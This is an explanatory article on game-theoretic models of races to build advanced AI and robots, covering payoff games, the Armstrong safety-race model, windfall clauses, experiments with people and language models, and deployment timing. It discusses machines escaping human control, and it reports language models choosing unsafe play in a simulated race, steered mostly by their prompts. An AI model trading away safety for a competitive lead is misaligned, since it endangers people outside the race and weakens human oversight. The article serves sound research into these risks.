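# Game theory on who will control advanced robots and when they will displace humans

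## The two questions and the basic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends partly on what the others choose. Researchers use it to study two questions about rivalry over advanced automation, which includes both software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves and the physical robots that such software can steer. The first question is who will control the machines, meaning who will have the power to decide what they do and keep others from deciding it. It could be the companies that develop them, the people who own those companies or buy the machines, or the governments with authority over both. It could also be nobody, if the machines escape human direction or if competition pushes every party into choices that none of them wanted. The second question is how early someone will put the machines to use and how fast the machines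 will displace people, either from paid work or from making decisions.

The answers to the two questions depend on each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly in order to argue against it. The paper defines AGI as systems at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The argument is that if AGI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, then a state that cares about its security has to get it before its rivals do. Wanting control therefore becomes a reason to move sooner. The paper cites a US congressional commission on China, which in 2024 advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

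Speed also changes who ends up in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, so they learn less about making it safe. A player that hurries to gain control therefore raises the chance that nobody ends up in control. Competition may also lead people to gradually hand over decisions to machines, even ones that do exactly what their users ask. Coming first may not bring domination if that requires a very long lead and rivals can steal the leader's models.

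### One table, three games

The players are two developers, A and B, each with a new generation of robots almost ready. Each has two strategies. It can be careful and finish its safety tests before release, or fast and release the robots as soon as they work. A payoff is a number for how good the result is for a player, all things considered. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
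|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. Being fast is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same is true for B. So both are fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

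This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard letters for the payoffs: T for the temptation of defecting alone (here 4), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff from cooperating alone (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same game. Either player can work out its best move from its own payoffs without knowing anything about the other.

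Suppose that a developer who rushes alone with half-tested robots loses most of its lead to accidents and recalls, so that T falls from 4 to 2 and nothing else changes. Against a careful B, A now does best by being careful (3 against 2). Against a fast B, it still does best by being fast (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, both careful and both fast, and both players prefer the careful one. This is a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some authors call it a trust dilemma, which fits because A's best move depends on what it expects of B. Two developers who both prefer restraint can therefore still both rush. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from care and 2p + (1 − p) from speed, so care is the better choice only when p is above one half. The Stanford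 Encyclopedia's example gives 4 for the shared stag, 3 for a hare and nothing to a hunter who goes after the stag alone, so a hunter has to be more than 75% sure of the other.

In the third game, T is 4 again, but if both sides rush, an accident ruins both, so P falls from 1 to −5. A still does better by being fast if B is careful (4 rather than 3), but does better by being careful if B is fast (0 rather than −5). This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other to see who swerves. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) explains that chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in whether P or S is larger, and that neither strategy dominates in chicken.

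| Game | T | R | P | S | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both fast |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both careful, or both fast |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | −5 | 0 | One fast and one careful |

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random. With these numbers, each is careful five times in six, so both rush and cause an accident once in 36 plays on average. Of the three games, Chicken bears most directly on who ends up in control, because the outcomes in the table leave one party ahead. The player who convinces the other that it will not slow down takes the lead, so a player can gain by making retreat impossible, for instance by building the factory before the tests are done.

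Researchers disagree about which game the rivalry over AI resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic dilemmas for testing AI systems, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over strike drones that kill without human confirmation. A verifiable limit would leave the two states roughly equal, but the minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival keeps to the limit, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes opposing work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who see the race as a trust dilemma. They argue that racing makes great-power war and loss of control over the machines so much more likely that restraint is the only sound course for a rational state.

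Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one position towards the other by changing one payoff at a time. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which they take to be the racers' own view. They first lower P to 1 to reflect the catastrophic risks of both sides racing, which leaves the best moves unchanged. They then lower T to 3, level with R, because of doubts about whether the winner could dominate, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is true of strict dominance, but on these numbers racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls weak dominance. Recommending restraint therefore requires a slightly lower T or a consideration outside the payoff table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer such a consideration, which is that a player who holds back makes its rival less likely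 to race. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If both sides racing made extinction likely enough, P would fall below S, and racing would no longer be the best reply to a rival who races.

The developers may not face a dilemma at all. If both would rather both rush than both take care, P exceeds R and the game is deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from such payoffs and produces a dilemma only by adding a risk of disaster that builds up over time.

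### Promises, and costs that fall on others

In the prisoner's dilemma above, A and B would both sign a pledge to be careful, because each would get 3 instead of 1. But if B believes the pledge, A gains by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, the inability to make a promise that others can rely on once keeping it is no longer in one's interest. (In the stag hunt, both sides would keep the same pledge without enforcement if each believed the other.) The problem gets worse as the prize gets larger. A state moving towards a decisive strategic advantage can promise not to use it against its neighbours, but once it has the advantage, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise. A state may therefore attack early because its rival cannot credibly rule out dominating it later, which is partly why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the risks of a race.

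Repetition helps. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and John Nash, commenting on the result, noted that in a game with no fixed end the players can sustain cooperation by a simple threat: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. With the payoffs above, steady care brings A 3 in every round, while a single rush brings 4 once and 1 from then on. If each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, care pays when

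$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out at δ of at least one third. That is a modest requirement for companies that expect to release new machines for years. But a decisive strategic advantage would amount to a last round. A player who thinks that its next release will settle the contest for good has a δ close to zero, and the threat of later retaliation does nothing to hold it back.

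An externality is a harm or benefit that one player's action brings to others and that the player therefore ignores. If B is careful and A switches from careful to fast, A gains 1 and B loses 3. The classic example is the common pasture, where each herdsman keeps the income from an extra cow but shares the damage to the grass with everyone else. In a race between developers, much of the damage may fall on people who are not players and whose losses are not in the table. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. They add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society.

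### From patent races to a shared disaster

A two-by-two table does not represent time. To study when robots might displace humans, modellers can draw on the economists who studied patent races around 1980, among them Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. Their basic tool is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event, in this case a discovery, happens given that it has not happened yet. Doraszelski (2003) calls the early models memoryless. In them, what a firm has learned so far does not affect its present effort, because the time to success follows an exponential distribution, whose hazard rate does not rise as the work goes on.

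If A makes the discovery at a rate $h_A$ and B at a rate $h_B$, the chance that A has won by time t is

$$\frac{h_A}{h_A+h_B}\times\left(1-e^{-(h_A+h_B)t}\right).$$

The fraction is a contest function, a formula that turns the players' efforts or leads into their chances of winning. It is used to answer "who", and the bracket is used to answer "when". Suppose A's rate is 0.3 a year and B's is 0.1. A then has a three in four chance of winning, and the average wait for the discovery is 1/0.4 years, or 30 months. If B spends enough to raise its rate to 0.3, A's chance drops to one half and the average wait drops to 20 months. By spending to improve its own chance of control, B also brings the expected date forward by ten months for everybody.

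These economists already worried about too much speed. In Loury's model, each firm invests more than is best for society, and too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum, and that an established monopolist may find it worthwhile to innovate before potential competitors do, to keep its monopoly. They also warned of research that is "excessively fast" and takes too little risk, but by risk they meant a project's chance of failing, not the harm to outsiders at issue in the present debate. A later paper, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that the memoryless models did not describe a race, since no firm could ever pull ahead. Once past work counts, a follower competes only if it has some way of jumping past the leader. Whether one firm ends up alone then depends on the technology and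 on what each firm can see of the other's progress.

In none of these models could one firm's research ruin all the others. Fudenberg and Koh note this gap and add a second hazard rate, for a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This rate works the same way as the first. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%. At 5% a year, it is about 61%. A disaster would hurt the leading firm too, so even a player who cares only about itself has some reason to slow down. The economist Thomas Schelling had made the general point by 1960 that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other while remaining rivals. Armstrong and colleagues included danger in the first formal model of an AI race in 2016. After several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh returned to Schelling's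 point to ask when competing firms would slow down unprompted.

### Assumed payoffs and single minds

Modellers assume the payoffs in these games, since nobody has measured them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to tell one game from another, but the other results depend on the numbers themselves. The one-half threshold in the stag hunt, the one-in-36 chance of an accident in chicken and the one-third chance of another round all change when the payoffs change. The order is also a judgement about things that have never happened, such as whether a lead in AI would bring domination. Any result from such a model depends on its assumptions, and most of the argument should be about whether those assumptions hold.

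The table also gives each developer or state a single ranking of outcomes, as if it had one mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Gregory Kavka's idea that even a single person may be a bundle of "subagents" with different wishes. A health-minded side and a taste-minded side each insist on their own choice of snack, and the person goes home with nothing, which both sides like less than an available compromise. The entry adds that this picture may suit corporations and governments, whose internal fights are often public. A developer has engineers, a safety team, a board and shareholders, and a quarrel among them may lead to "A is fast" even if none of them would have chosen it. This omission is serious for the question of who controls the machines, because a shareholders' vote or a minister's order inside what the table counts as one player may decide the answer.

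## The safety race, and how people and language models play it

In a two-by-two game, a developer can only be careful or fast, but a real developer can drop a single safety test and keep the rest, and it rarely starts level with its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later published in *AI & Society* (2016), models this more gradual choice. It shows how much safety a leading team can keep without losing its lead when others are close behind.

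### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between several teams to build the first AI, which they assume is so powerful that only the winner matters. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish an AI, so their safety levels don't affect the danger.

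If the winning team's AI works, that team gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds a rival's win. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works. At e = 0.4, it finds a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1, just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

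The maximum capability μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so dropping precautions seldom changes which team is ahead. If μ is 0.1, a team that is behind can nearly always take the lead that way.

### How much safety the leader can keep

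Suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that A is ahead of B by Δ (delta). If A chooses safety s, B can overtake only by going below s − Δ, and its payoff from doing so is just under s − Δ. If B stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. B therefore leaves A alone as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A's payoff is its safety level s, so A wants the highest s that does not tempt B to overtake. This is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

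Suppose A's capability is 1.2, B's is 0.9 and enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.3, so it keeps a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If A chose 0.8 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to B than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. When A chooses 0.6, B gets 0.3 whether it wins or stays behind, so it has no reason to try to win. If enmity were 1, A could keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%. If enmity were 0.3 or less, A could take every precaution.

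The formula gives the safest equilibrium, but outcomes with less safety can also be equilibria. B is going to lose anyway, so cutting its precautions further leaves it no worse off, and A then has to cut its own to stay ahead.

Team A wins in this example, and it would also have won if both teams had taken full precautions. The most capable team wins under all three assumptions about information that Armstrong and colleagues examine. In their model, racing therefore makes it more likely that the AI escapes everyone's control or destroys what the teams were competing for, without changing which team would control it.

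### What raises the danger

To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that n teams might have. If every team knows every capability and μ is at least as large as e, the chance is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{(n+1)\,e}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{e}{\mu}\right)^{n+1}\right].$$

They derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

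| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

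Disaster becomes less likely as the weight of skill, μ, rises. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and full information, the chance of disaster is 42% at μ = 1, 23% at μ = 2 and 12% at μ = 4. Technology largely determines μ, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They expect more from lowering enmity, through joint projects or shared discoveries, and from encouraging teams to merge.

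Surprisingly, the columns of the table show that teams that know more take more risks. Consider two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ = 2 and enmity 0.5, both at full safety. If one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.025. But the cut also creates a 10% risk of disaster if the team wins, and it already had a one in two chance of winning, so this risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, more than the gain. If the same team knows that it is 0.05 behind, the same cut wins the race outright. Information therefore makes risk-taking attractive in close races. It also reassures a leader that is far ahead, but that leader would have been just as careful without it.

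Disaster can be more likely when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 0.2, the chance of disaster is 44% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if each also knows its rival's. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes risks even when the rival is weaker. With full information, any leader that is at least 0.2 ahead takes full precautions.

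This result concerns information about how capable each team is, so it applies to only some of the calls for AI companies to be more open. The model does not cover a rule that would make companies show what precautions they take. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. In 2013 they thought that real teams were close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish their systems' test scores have moved some way from that case.

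The simple score also drew an objection from a reader on the forum LessWrong, who pointed out in *ai arms race* that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all in the real world. If so, the first precautions might speed a team up, and no team would cut its precautions to near zero. The model predicts who wins and how dangerously, but not when, because teams choose once and can't respond to each other over time as they can in later models.

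### Sharing the prize

Teams cut safety because losing is bad for them, so making losing less bad should help. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They mainly wanted a fairer distribution. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the Armstrong model to see how it would affect safety.

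The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize. A firm may value the chosen causes less than its own profits, so Bova and colleagues add a donation enmity, here called d, which measures how bad it is for the firm that the money goes to those causes, again on a scale where a disaster is 1. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 − τd and a loser gets 1 − τd − (1 − τ)e. The difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Measured against the winner's new payoff, enmity becomes

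$$e' = \frac{(1-\tau)\,e}{1-\tau d},$$

and the winner's safety becomes Δ/e′, up to a maximum of 1.

In the earlier example the lead was 0.3 and enmity 0.5, so A kept a safety level of 0.6. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. This is less than A's lead, so A takes full precautions. A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and B's from 0.3 to 0.65. A is better off even after giving away half its winnings, because it no longer has a 40% chance of losing everything.

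Bova and colleagues find that firms would often want such a clause. With two firms, μ = 2 and enmity 0.5, firms that do not yet know who is ahead gain from pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, since the firms have more to lose without a clause. Once the firms know their positions, A in the example would still accept some clause up to a donation enmity of about 0.63. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe already would refuse any clause, because it would be giving up winnings for safety it already has. Its refusal would stop the plan, since the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

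Bova and colleagues call the commitment credible because firms seldom want to leave it in the middle of the race. But it is hardest to keep after the race, when the AI works and the danger has passed. The winner can then have 1 by keeping everything or 0.9 by honouring the clause. This is a commitment problem of the kind described earlier, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge O'Keefe's concern that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They also assume that the prize can be divided. Profits can be, but the power to decide what the machines do is harder to divide, and a firm that gives away half its profits may keep all of that power. The clause could therefore make the race safer and still leave the winner in sole control.

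### Safe or unsafe, round after round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into W rounds. In each round, a developer plays either safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it v steps, where v is greater than 1. The developers share an income b in each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish gets a large prize B. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that takes away everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2.

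Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to simulate a population of 100 developers. These developers tend to copy whoever earns more and sometimes try something else, rather than working out the perfectly rational choice. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

If the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, only B matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, set out the payoffs per round. Two safe developers get B/2W each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner, so each gets vB/2W if no setback occurs. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets vB/W if no setback occurs, and the safe one gets nothing. Everyone is better off if all play safe when

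$$1 > (1-p)v, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 1-\frac{1}{v}.$$

But developers will copy safe play only if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires

$$\frac{1}{2} > (1-p)v\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\right), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 1-\frac{1}{3v}.$$

If unsafe play is one and a half times as fast as safe play, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers choose safety on their own, so regulation adds nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they race although they would all earn more by being safe, so a rule that enforces safety makes them all better off. Below 33%, racing is best for all of them because getting the prize in two thirds of the time is worth the risk, and a rule that slowed them down would do harm.

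Han and colleagues find that developers can be too careful in a very long race, where the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. Their model includes a simple form of regulation, in which others may discover unsafe play and the developer then loses that round's income. For example, the income might be 4 per round, the safety cost 1, the chance of discovery 50% and the risk of a setback 20%. By the payoffs in Cimpeanu and colleagues, a safe developer then gets 1 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets 0.96 against a safe rival and 1.2 against an unsafe one. Safe play is better against either rival, so everyone plays safe and gets 1, although everyone would get 1.2 if all took the risk. Without the chance of discovery they would all take it, so in this case the regulation causes the loss.

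These conclusions depend on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. Their results for the short race held when they also tried versions in which a setback hits the other racers. Counting harm to outsiders would lower the risk at which universal safety becomes the better outcome, and regulation would help in some cases where it now seems harmful. The 33% threshold is therefore too high for a technology that could displace many workers or injure bystanders.

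Each developer is also equally likely to compete with any other, which is unusual. Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled the same race on networks. The results hardly changed when every developer had the same small number of rivals, but unsafe play became much rarer in both short and long races when a few developers had very many rivals and most had few. They infer that a regulator might influence the whole population by concentrating on a few well-connected firms.

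### People in pairs

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this kind of race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In each round, playing safe moved the company forward 1 step and playing unsafe moved it 1.5. If both played safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both played unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

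Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 at the 10% level, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the game would be a stag hunt at the two higher levels. But players can change their behaviour during the race. Someone who plays unsafe once and then stays safe finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and takes the whole prize at little risk, so always playing safe is never an equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Domingos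 and Han compare is to start safe and then copy the rival, which keeps two such players safe throughout.

From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, and that people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task would play the race more unsafely. The results supported neither prediction. The higher rate at 10% may not be due to the lower risk, because Domingos and Han added that group later and recruited a different mix of people. About 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

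The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. When both had just played safe, each extra step of a player's lead cut that player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This second result only just reaches statistical significance, and it no longer does if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just played unsafe and the rival had played safe, a bigger lead went with slightly more unsafe play.

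The effect of the rival's last move is better supported, but its size is uncertain. In Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. Some of what looks like copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. The experiment makes it plausible that people match a rival's unsafe play and gives weaker support to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

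### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, compared these players with large language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player race under the same rules, each against a copy of itself. The comparison used 420 records of play from the models, 60 for each, and 340 from humans.

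Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models played unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The table shows these rates alongside the human rates from the second round on and the evolutionary model's prediction.

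| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Neither the people nor these five models show the sharp drop in unsafe play that the theory predicts between 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 behaved most like a calculating player, making unsafe choices in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. The model figures come from only ten races at each risk level, so small differences between them mean little.

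GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players carried the most predictive weight. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in how much weight the rival's last move carried, at 51%, although it played unsafe less than half as often as they did.

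People also varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues found eleven typical patterns of play, which covered 87% of the records, and human players produced all eleven. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95% of its races, and Claude Opus 5 followed one of two in all of its races. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent a whole industry would miss most of the variety in human play.

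The instructions had the largest effect. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, with six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. If a company let such a model make its safety decisions, whoever wrote the prompt could influence the outcome more than the actual risk did.

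It is less clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues put 685 comprehension questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its play depended on which letter stood for which action. A model that chooses "safe" may be responding to the word. The larger models may do better, but this test did not include them.

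Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually means more danger. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races are a poor test of the model's prediction.

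### From the laboratory to the company

A laboratory game can test whether people behave as a theory predicts when its assumptions hold. In this game, the evolutionary model predicted that unsafe play would almost disappear at 90% risk, but people played unsafe more than half the time. This is a reason to distrust policies that depend on developers finding the equilibrium, such as a penalty set just high enough to make safety the best reply.

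The percentages themselves do not apply to real companies. Participants played for a few pounds and knew the exact odds of a setback, which no company knows for its own systems. They decided alone, with no board, safety team, regulator or reputation to consider. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a disaster in the Armstrong model ruins everyone, and a real one could ruin people who were not racing. Participants might have been more careful if their choices had endangered others, or less careful if others had shared the cost.

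The biggest gap is that Domingos and Han did not test the effect of competition. They conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but they varied only the risk, and every participant in their experiment had a rival and the same prize for finishing ahead. To learn how much of the unsafe play comes from competition, an experimenter would have to let some people develop alone, or pay them for how far they got whether or not they were ahead. Domingos and Han propose testing monitoring, binding commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown in the same game. Those tests could at least compare the remedies, since people would face the same race under each.

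## When to deploy if a rival may deploy first

Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot predict when someone will deploy an AI. To do that, a model has to quantify the downside of waiting. For a single decider with no rival, waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer but delays any benefits it would bring.

### One decider and no rival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models a society whose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. The society chooses how many years to use the AI. Jones shows that it should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. He puts the current value in the United States at about 6 years of consumption, and it rises as people get richer.

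How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the society uses the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If the appeal fades faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 in Jones's formula), the society stops using the AI after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5 and the society should not start.

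In a second model, the whole risk comes when the society adopts the AI. With the same coefficient of 2, Jones finds that 10% growth justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit with 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives directly offset the risk of dying. Jones does not consider waiting until the AI is safer.

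Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that possibility the main question. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years, by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The yearly death rates before and after are then m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research goes on. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

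$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. This amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk is down to 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for other cases:

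| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and research makes steady but slow progress. If research is very fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement.

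A 19% chance of killing everyone is high, but it is acceptable in the model because the model counts only people now alive, most of whom will die within decades anyway. Bostrom says he chose this viewpoint to study one part of the problem and that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Giving more weight to the near future also lengthens the delay, from 9.4 years to 11.3 with a 3% yearly discount rate.

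Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is finished, when researchers can test it. In many of his cases it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. A rival is also most likely to be close behind during that pause.

### What a rival does to the value of waiting

Economists call the right to delay an irreversible investment a real option. Suppose that deploying a system earns 100 if it works and loses 80 if it fails, and that both outcomes are equally likely. Deploying now is worth 10 on average. If a year of tests would show whether the system works, the developer can wait and deploy it only if it does, which is worth 50 on average.

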